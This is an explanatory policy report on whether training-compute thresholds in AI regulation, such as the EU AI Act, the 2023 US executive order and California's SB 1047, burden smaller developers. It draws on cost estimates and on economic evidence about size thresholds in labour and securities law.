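# Do compute thresholds in AI law discourage innovation by smaller developers?

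## What compute thresholds are and why they are said to hurt smaller developers

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above which a legal duty applies to the developer. Laws state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26, and newer state laws in California and New York use the same figure. Developers whose models exceed a threshold mostly have to test them for dangerous abilities, notify a government, or publish safety plans and report incidents.

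Supporters of these laws describe the threshold as an exemption, since almost everyone who builds with AI falls below it and so has no duties under the law. Critics reply that it imposes costs on young companies just as they start to compete with the largest ones, or gives them a reason to train smaller models than they otherwise would. Much of the disagreement is about how much computation the thresholds represent in practice and who can afford it.

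### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts while it processes text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. That gives the usual estimate for a "dense" model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

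training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies this formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12), and the AI Act's threshold is about 130 times higher. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 24 trillion tokens would reach it.

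Unlike a dense model, a "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only part of the network, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, counts only the parameters active for each token. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieves. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%.

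Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. The AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments and, when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), the training of the larger model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only the main training run (pre-training). They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to that total, and measuring every fine-tuned version again would bring many more companies under the rules. Their figure predates reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which rely more on training after the main run, so the gap between the two ways of counting has probably grown.

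### What a run at each threshold costs

The hardware method can also be used to estimate how much it costs to reach a threshold. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI. At 40%, a chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the costs are as follows.

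| Training compute | Chip-hours | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 32 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32,000 | $139 million |

Heim and Koessler estimated half as much: $7 million for 10^25 and $70 million for 10^26. Their assumed rent of $1.80 an hour explains only a little of the difference, and the rest comes from chip speed. Their totals imply that each chip runs at about 70% of its peak, well above the typical range. Both sets of figures cover a single successful run and exclude salaries, failed attempts and the experiments that come before a large run.

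Some 2026 prices raise these estimates and others lower them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which raises the cost of 10^26 FLOP from $118 million to $163 million. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated 2026) gives Amazon's list price for reserved blocks of H100s as $5.97 an hour in October 2026. At that rate the same run would cost about $415 million, though few buyers of that size would pay list price.

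Newer chips should make the run cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 deliver about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per purchase dollar as an H100. If the full saving reached the developer, 10^26 FLOP would cost between $60 million and $80 million. However, developers who rent chips have not seen that saving. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023. At those prices, a new chip would have to do more than three times as much work per hour as an older one to be the better deal. The comparison is rough because each group mixes several models.

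Smaller laboratories mostly rent their chips, usually for one to three years at a time according to SemiAnalysis. A company that needs 3,200 chips for a 90-day run at 10^25 FLOP, but has to sign for a year at $2.35 per chip-hour, commits about $66 million, although the run uses only $16 million of it. The company can use the remaining hours for other work, but it has to raise the money first. So $14 million is a fair price for the computation but underestimates what a company needs to get near the EU's line.

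### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators who want duties to apply before a model is released need a measure that is available by then. The number of users is unknown until after release, and nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. Developers plan their training compute from the start because they have to budget for it. Cloud companies can also confirm the total without seeing the model or its data, because they bill by the chip-hour.

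Compute also gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, and its abilities tend to improve as those errors fall. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods would produce a weaker model.

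Defenders of thresholds admit that compute is only a proxy for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) gives the example of MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery model. Researchers reversed its goal so that it looked for toxic molecules, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A very large model, on the other hand, may be harmless.

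Both papers therefore recommend the threshold as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should decide whether the developer has to do anything more. Heim and Koessler state the general principle that cruder measures should trigger less costly duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Much of the argument about smaller developers is about whether a given law follows that principle.

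Defenders argue that thresholds are fair because a company that can pay for a training run at the threshold can also pay to comply, and everyone else is exempt. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that if the threshold rises slowly over time, only a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, will ever have to comply. It says that testing every new model for dangerous abilities instead would be "a death knell for many startups".

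That is persuasive against a rule that every model must undergo testing, but less so against critics who would prefer no such duty, or one that depends on a company's revenue. The claim about who has to comply also depends on where the threshold is set. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and their developers included France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and China's Zhipu as well as the largest companies. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released only in February 2025. The essay's description was therefore roughly accurate for a threshold of 10^26 when it appeared, but already too generous for one of 10^25.

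### Which smaller developers the objection concerns

Smaller developers are in very different positions. Most adapt models that others have built, as a university laboratory might, or a ten-person company that fine-tunes an openly available model for hospitals. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One per cent of that would cost about $530,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and many of these groups spend far less. Under the Commission's guidelines, as the law firm Slaughter and May summarises them, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $18 million. A threshold is therefore very unlikely to apply to these groups directly. It could still hurt them if its duties led a larger developer to delay or withhold an open model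 they had planned to build on.

A well-funded start-up that trains its own models from scratch is more exposed. With $50 million from investors, it could cross 10^25 FLOP in one ambitious training run but could not reach 10^26. A tenfold difference in the threshold therefore decides whether this company has to think about the law at all.

Mid-sized laboratories such as Mistral have already crossed the lower threshold, so the objection about costs applies to them today. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or about $15 million of computation at $2 per chip-hour, and that its successor took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is also 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so if the public had reason to know about GPT-4's risks, it is hard to see why it had no reason to know about the risks of Mistral Large's successor.

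### How a threshold could discourage innovation

The most direct harm is the fixed cost of compliance. A safety plan takes roughly as much legal and technical work to write at a small company as at a large one. If the duties cost an illustrative $1 million per model, they would add 7% to the computing bill for a run at 10^25 FLOP and 0.7% at 10^26. The cost depends heavily on the type of duty, because publishing a document is much cheaper than testing for dangerous abilities. Pistillo and co-authors note that thorough testing and audits may constrain small organisations because they are slow and expensive. They make this point against testing everyone, but it applies equally to a small developer above the threshold.

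Spending records from covered companies of different sizes would show how serious this is, if they separated the costs the law added from what each company already spent on safety. The critics would have a strong case if the added costs were about the same for large and small companies, and the smaller ones then released fewer models or released them later. Such records would be much better evidence than estimates that either side commissions before a law takes effect.

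A threshold can also hurt a company that never crosses it, if investors expect it to cross later. That expectation is reasonable. Chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that pace the price of a fixed amount of computation falls tenfold in just under six years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators could raise the threshold as more models cross it, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that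 the Commission had not committed to doing so.

These forecasts count models, though, and the largest developers release several each, so the number of small companies above the threshold will be lower than the totals. Evidence that investors hold back would have to come from funding data. Funding might fall for start-ups that train large models but not for those that only build products on top of them, and this gap might open in a place after it passed a law but not in places without one. A financing contract that capped the size of a company's training runs would be far more convincing than an investor's statement that a law is frightening, which an investor can make without committing to anything.

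Developers may also train a smaller model, or postpone a larger one, to stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler count it as a strength of compute thresholds that nobody can easily get under one without building a weaker model, but a critic would count the weaker model as a loss. Some avoidance would only involve bookkeeping. Pistillo and co-authors warn that companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute, which would deprive the public of information without making any model worse. Under the EU's rules, distillation falls somewhere between these two kinds of avoidance, since the parent model's training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total.

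The statistical sign of avoidance is bunching, an unusual number of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Public data are too imprecise to reveal it. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of about 31. In mid-2025 it listed 22 further models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out as being over. A model deliberately held to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would look the same in these data as one at 2 × 10^25. Telling them apart would require the developers' own training records, or an insider's account of a training run that the company cut short because of the law.

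## What size thresholds did to small firms in other fields

Governments have set size thresholds in labour and securities law for decades, and economists have measured how firms respond to some of them. The best evidence comes from France, where extra labour rules apply from 50 employees, and from the United States, where an audit rule applies to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors. Firms near each threshold changed their behaviour, or at least what they reported. How much innovation was lost is less certain, and the French estimates depend on conditions that may not hold for compute thresholds. The European Union's data protection regulation is a useful contrast because it makes few exceptions for small firms.

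### How economists detect avoidance

If a threshold had no influence on firms, their number would change smoothly with size, with slightly fewer firms at 50 employees than at 49, and slightly fewer again at 51. Bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold, suggests that some stayed small on purpose. To measure it, economists sort firms into narrow size bands, set aside the bands near the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many firms would be near the threshold without the rule, and any excess over that number is the estimate of bunching.

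*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala 2023) applied this method to the American audit rule, using bands $1 million wide. For 2003–2015, the curve predicted 1,121 annual filings from companies between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 151 higher, an excess of 13%. There was no detectable excess in the ten years before the rule, so some unrelated feature of the number 75 is unlikely to explain it.

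A small excess is hard to interpret, though, because it may mean either that the rule is cheap to obey or that staying small is expensive, and Dharmapala could not observe the cost of staying small. The method also assumes that the rule does not affect firms far from the threshold, so it would miss a start-up that never found investors because they expected the rule to apply to it one day.

### France's labour rules at 50 employees

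French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget, appoint a union representative, and send the Labour Ministry detailed information on their staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using French tax records from 1995 to 2007 and concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Firms clustered at 49 employees, and the number of firms dropped sharply at 50. In an average year, about 700 firms grew past 47 employees, but only about 550 grew past 49.

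Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the rules from the distribution of firm sizes. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a fixed proportion each time size doubles. French firms follow one such pattern up to the bulge below 50 workers, and a second, lower one among larger firms. Garicano and colleagues calculated what extra cost would lead profit-seeking managers to produce this break, and got 2.3% of the wage bill, minus a fixed amount equal to 94% of one worker's wages. A firm that hired its fiftieth worker would take on costs of about a fifth of an average wage (50 × 0.023 − 0.94 = 0.21), and a firm with 100 workers would bear about 1.4 wages. To explain the odd fixed saving, they suggest that firms may run a little better once they have to collect so much information about their staff.

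The French rules therefore cost a firm more as it grows, whereas critics of compute thresholds worry about costs that are the same for small and large developers.

The estimated loss to the French economy is 3.4% of GDP, which seems very large for rules that require some committees and reports. More than half of it comes from the assumption that French wages cannot fall enough to offset the cost of the rules, so unemployment rises. With fully flexible wages, the loss is 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it the money and time that firms spend on complying. Only 0.02% of GDP is lost because firms are the wrong size. Small firms gain in this model because they are exempt from the rules, which also lower the wages they pay.

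It is also unclear how many firms really stopped growing. Employers declare their own headcount on tax forms. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, 2022) rebuilt firm sizes from the social security records that employers file for each worker, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared. They conclude that many firms declared fewer workers than they had. Under-reporting carried little risk of punishment and allowed a firm to go without a works council.

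Garicano and colleagues had thought cheating was unlikely to matter much, because France employed about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. They had also found a less pronounced drop at 50 in the social security records. Investment per worker jumped near the threshold, as it would if firms bought machines instead of hiring, but it would also appear higher if firms understated their workforce. On balance, the 3.4% figure is probably too high.

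Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked at patents as well as size. Their data cover 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007, each with 10 to 100 employees at the start. The share of firms that have filed a patent rises with size but dips just below 50 employees. Because the dip could have other causes, they also tested how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products rose. A 10% larger market normally increased a firm's patenting by about 1.1%, but the response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

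The dip in patenting just below the threshold is better evidence of avoidance than the cluster of firms at 49 workers, and under-reporting does not easily explain it. Firms that hide workers are larger than they appear, and larger firms patent more, so hidden workers should raise the share of firms just below the threshold that patent.

From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. A similar effect in AI would be alarming, but most of the loss does not come from firms that stay below the threshold. In an earlier version, which put the total loss at 5.4%, Aghion and colleagues attributed four-fifths of it to less innovation per firm, and in the published version they place most of this reduction among firms that have already reached a certain size.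 Those firms innovate less because the rules take a share of the profit from every further expansion. A duty that costs the same however large a developer becomes would not have this effect on a company far above the threshold, though it could still discourage one about to cross it.

The missing patents were also the less important ones. The rules had no measurable effect on radical inventions, whether Aghion and colleagues judged novelty by later citations or by the patent's wording. A firm gains little by growing to 51 employees, so if it innovates at all, it has reason to aim for enough growth to justify taking on the extra rules. An AI start-up might likewise skip a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP and save its money for a much larger one. These figures exclude the value of the rules to workers. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated only the costs and that the rules could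 still have net benefits.

### The American audit rule at $75 million

AI transparency laws have more in common with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's safeguards against false accounts, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The threshold is $75 million of "public float", the market value of shares held by outsiders. Companies below it received repeated extensions and then, in 2010, a permanent exemption from the auditor's check.

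Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies that had to comply with Section 404 against similar companies that could wait. Some companies had probably shrunk to avoid the rule, which would have distorted the comparison, so Iliev used each company's float in 2002, before the threshold mattered, to predict which side it would be on in 2004. In this small sample of 301 companies, compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, cite a draft of Iliev's study as finding that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year. They also quote an industry association's estimate that Section 404 cost the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.5%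 of revenue, and some small companies almost 3%.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the exemption kept companies small. They used 6,946 yearly records from before and after the rule, and compared exempt companies with covered ones whose shares were worth no more than $150 million. After the rule, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to covered ones, to be under $75 million a year later. Exempt companies with a float above $45 million, which were closest to the $75 million threshold, cut investment by 3.3% of their assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

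Some of the avoidance was cosmetic. The law measured a company's float once a year, at the end of its second quarter, and exempt companies released more bad news in that quarter, which would have lowered their share price when float was measured. But the cut in investment was a real loss of the kind that critics of AI thresholds fear. Companies also had an unusually strong incentive to stay below the threshold, because until the end of 2005 a covered company could regain its exemption only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. AI developers face a similar problem with any one model, because the number of operations used to train it can't be reduced afterward.

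Cost may not have been the only reason firms avoided the audit. Better financial controls make it harder for managers to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, so some managers may have avoided the audit to protect their own interests. Gao and colleagues could not separate the two motives. The same doubt would arise about an AI developer that stayed below a threshold, because it might be avoiding either the expense or the disclosure. The public has much more reason to regret a developer avoiding disclosure than one avoiding expense.

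Avoidance also faded with time. Dharmapala found that almost all the bunching occurred between 2003 and 2009 and that it nearly vanished from 2010, even though the exemption, by then permanent, should have been worth more than when it was temporary. Falling compliance costs could plausibly explain this. In 2007, the body that oversees auditors dropped procedures it considered unnecessary, and GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the cost of the auditor's check had fallen for companies of all sizes by 2013. If so, studies from the first years of a rule will overstate its lasting effect, and for some time every study of AI thresholds will come from those early years.

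More recent costs look modest. In GAO's sample of 96 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and generally levelled off afterwards. That increase is about 1.6% of the $14 million that 10^25 FLOP costs at $2 per chip-hour. The sample is not representative, and audit fees exclude the staff time and software a company needs to prepare for the audit.

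The exemption may also harm investors. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported weak financial controls, compared with 59% of those that required the auditor's check. With so few companies, this is only suggestive, but a count of compliance costs leaves out this kind of harm.

In 2020 the US securities regulator added a revenue test, which exempts companies with a float of up to $700 million if their revenue is below $100 million. The regulator had in mind biotechnology firms, which can be valuable for years before they sell anything. An AI start-up that spends heavily on training before it has customers is in much the same position, but a threshold based on spending treats it as a large company.

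### Data protection without an exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives organisations with fewer than 250 employees some relief from record-keeping, but its main duties on handling personal data apply to a lone app developer as well as to Google.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimate, using a model of the market, that GDPR reduced the long-run value consumers get from apps by about a third.

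The departures are less worrying than they sound, because the count treats an abandoned torch app the same as a popular game. The fall in new apps matters more because nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed, and half as many attempts probably means fewer successes. But the regulation reached the whole store at once, so the estimates depend heavily on timing, and other changes to the store in 2018 could account for part of the fall.

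This evidence counts mainly against AI rules that have no threshold. The app developers who left resemble people who adapt existing models, whom a compute threshold exempts. A law that required everyone who adapts a model to write a safety plan might well have effects like the GDPR's.

### How far compute resembles firm size

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute differs from the measures of size in other laws. A bank that stays below a capital threshold gives up growth it wants, whereas compute is an expense, so a developer that gets the same results with less of it saves money and also avoids the rule. Ball cites an openly available model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. He would keep reporting requirements for the largest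 training runs but would not use compute to trigger heavier regulation.

The contrast is convincing for revenue and bank capital but weaker for staff. Wages are an expense too, and French employers seem to have replaced some workers with machines and longer hours. When Garicano and colleagues included machines in their model, the estimated loss fell from 3.4% of GDP to about 2.5%. By the same logic, a compute threshold should do less harm to innovation if developers can easily replace computation with better data or methods. The public would also learn less, since more capable models would stay below the threshold.

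The largest developers probably do not want to use less compute overall. A company that doubles its efficiency can halve its computing bill, or it can spend the same amount on a better model. The rapid growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP suggests that leading companies have mostly chosen the better model. Ball's argument applies better to a start-up with $50 million, which has to economise anyway and may lose little by stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

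If avoidance is that easy, it should be common, but there are too few models to tell. Dharmapala had more than 1,100 filings in the range just below $75 million, while Epoch AI had found only 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. If AI developers reacted as strongly as the American companies did, with 13% more models than expected just below the threshold, that range would need to contain about 220 models before the excess stood out from chance by the usual test of two standard deviations. If avoidance raised the number of models there by half, 16 would be enough. So only a very strong reaction would be visible in current numbers, even if public estimates of compute were accurate.

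*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial models have no published figure for total training compute. The paper lists Meta's Llama 3 70B at an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in the range below the EU's threshold where one would look for avoidance. But Meta later released Llama 3.1 405B, at almost four times the threshold, so the smaller model isn't evidence that the company was limiting compute to avoid it. Training runs also grow in large jumps. A French firm hires one worker at a time and can stop at 49, but a developer's next model may use several times as much compute as its last and pass a threshold that no earlier model came close to.

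No well-known published study tests whether AI models bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Finding no bunching today would be weak evidence that developers ignore the thresholds. A better test might follow the French study of export demand by comparing developers that raise similar, unusually large sums of money. If a threshold affects developers' decisions, the next models of those just below it should grow less than the next models of those further away. This test doesn't depend on visible bunching, but it requires the developers' own training records.

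## The 2023 US executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report to the federal government but left them free to release their models. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) used the same threshold but imposed much heavier duties. It would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

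A training run at 10^26 FLOP cost about $139 million, more than most start-ups could afford. Smaller developers had more reason to worry about other provisions of the order and the bill. The order set a much lower threshold for biological models. SB 1047 at first also covered models that performed similarly to those above the compute threshold, and later versions had a separate test for fine-tuning. The bill would also have held large developers partly responsible for what others did with their open models.

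### The reporting duty in the executive order

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. It applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

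Until the government issued testing guidelines, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, such as those on biological weapons or hacking, so a company that had done little testing had little to report. This requirement roughly fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. But companies reported to the government in confidence, so the public learned nothing directly from the reports.

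Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's theoretical peak reached 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A start-up that rents its chips would not own a cluster close to that size.

The order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was only 10^23 FLOP. Training at that scale costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory or a young biotechnology company could afford. A lower threshold is defensible here because small specialised models can be dangerous, as the MegaSyn experiment showed. But compute thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that anyone who can pay for the training can also pay to comply, and that argument is much weaker when training costs $140,000 than when it costs $139 million.

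### Commerce's estimates and the objections to them

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would notify the department every quarter of their current activities and their plans for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

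The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time.

Trade associations thought this estimate was far too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, said that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), said that a single report would need input from staff who run the chips, test the models, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. It asked for annual reports, while CCIA would have accepted annual or half-yearly ones. None of them offered its own estimate.

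The missing number matters little for a run at 10^26 FLOP. At an illustrative $150 an hour, 333 hours cost $50,000, or 0.04% of the computing bill for such a run. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be under 0.4%. At 10^23 FLOP, though, the same $50,000 would add more than a third to the computing bill. A small laboratory with one biological model would probably have less to report, but a fixed compliance cost could discourage a developer at this scale.

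Commerce found that the rule would not significantly affect small organisations, but it left biological models to a separate survey, so its estimates exclude the developers most likely to be small. It also used a definition under which a small business may have up to $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees. A start-up that had raised $200 million but had hardly any customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still count as small. Commerce said that such computing power is "not typically available to small entities". This may have been true in 2024, but it depends on how investors fund AI companies, which is hard to judge from revenue.

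SIIA (2024), an association of nearly 400 information companies, was one of the few objectors to mention start-ups. It worried that quarterly reports would burden "emerging start-ups and businesses eager to leverage AI". It did not explain how the rule would apply to them, and most companies that only use AI would never be subject to the rule.

Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, described a more plausible problem with the rule, which covered activities that a company "planned". A start-up might have an early idea for a very large model without the money to train it, and Mozilla asked when such an idea would become a plan. It also said that raising the thresholds as technology advanced would protect smaller organisations, and proposed a review every six months.

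Open-source projects posed a different difficulty because they may have no clear owner. Mozilla asked what an American volunteer would owe the government if a project they contributed to crossed the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that the duty to report who owned and possessed a model could drive such contributors away. These are good questions about a badly defined duty, but they were hypothetical in 2024 because a volunteer project would still have needed someone to pay for over $100 million of computation.

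The Center for Data Innovation also wanted to replace the compute threshold with one based on performance, since a model trained with less compute may be more dangerous than a larger one. That change would be worse for an efficient start-up, which a compute threshold exempts however good its model is. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, instead asked for a stricter rule, with fuller quarterly reports and a confidential channel for employees.

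### How SB 1047's definition changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, the bill covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP or could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with that much.

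The performance clause would have kept the law from going out of date as training methods improved, but it would also have removed much of the certainty that a compute threshold gives small developers. Duties would have begun before training, when a developer could only guess how well its model would perform. By May 2024, the clause compared new models with one trained on more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Reaching that performance would have cost less each year, so the clause would have covered smaller and smaller companies.

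A covered developer could have avoided most of the bill's duties by certifying that its model could not have a dangerous capability. But it would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury, so a start-up would have needed good lawyers even to establish that it qualified for this exemption.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, dropped the performance clause. To be covered, a model now had to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computation at average cloud prices. If a developer fine-tuned an existing model with more than 25% of the original compute, the result would no longer count as a derived model. Later that month, the legislature replaced the 25% test with a fixed threshold, making anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP responsible for the result. In August, it also required this fine-tuning to cost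 more than $10 million.

Suppose a start-up with $50 million spends $44 million on 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP of computation. It can use this to train its own model or to fine-tune a large open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Version of SB 1047 | If the start-up trains its own model | If it fine-tunes the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Has duties if the model should match a 2024 model trained above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt, but the original developer might have to impose conditions |
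| 5 June 2024 | Exempt | Exempt, because it uses 16% of the original compute |
| Late June 2024 | Exempt | Has duties |
| Final text, August 2024 | Exempt | Has duties, because the computation costs more than $10 million |

To match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the start-up would need methods about three times as efficient as those of 2024. A strong team could realistically aim for that, so the early text could have applied to the start-up. Under the texts from June onwards, it could train its own model without any duties. The later texts were stricter than the 5 June text if it fine-tuned the open model instead, although few start-ups would spend $44 million on fine-tuning.

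The cost tests would have had little effect at first. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $42 million, so any developer that used enough compute to be covered would also have spent well over $10 million. The $10 million floor would have mattered only if prices fell by more than three-quarters or if regulators lowered the compute figure, which they could have done from 2027. The $100 million test would have mattered sooner. If the price of compute had halved, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to spend $100 million, so the effective threshold would have risen without any action by regulators.

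Regulators could not have changed either dollar threshold, except to adjust for inflation. A start-up that trained its own models for less than $100 million would therefore have stayed exempt unless the legislature passed another law. The executive order protected smaller developers less, because it had no cost threshold and they depended on the government to raise the compute threshold in time.

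### The fear of crossing the threshold

The start-up incubator Y Combinator, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, campaigned against SB 1047. Part of their case concerned start-ups that would cross the threshold themselves. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on a model in 2024, but their investors hope they will be able to within a few years.

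The final text of SB 1047 would have required the developers it covered to protect their models from theft, be able to shut them down, and publish a redacted version of their safety plans before training began. Before release, they would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or comparable disasters, and take reasonable care to prevent this. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to up to 30% for later violations.

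Larger training runs carried larger penalties, but the audits and safety plans were largely a fixed cost, and neither side seems to have estimated that cost well. Even $1 million a year would hardly stop a company with $100 million to spend. A delayed release, or a court case over what counts as reasonable care, could cost much more.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected the objection in its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It said that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", and that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what large developers already claimed to do. The second point answers the objection better for OpenAI than for a new company, which might not yet have a safety team.

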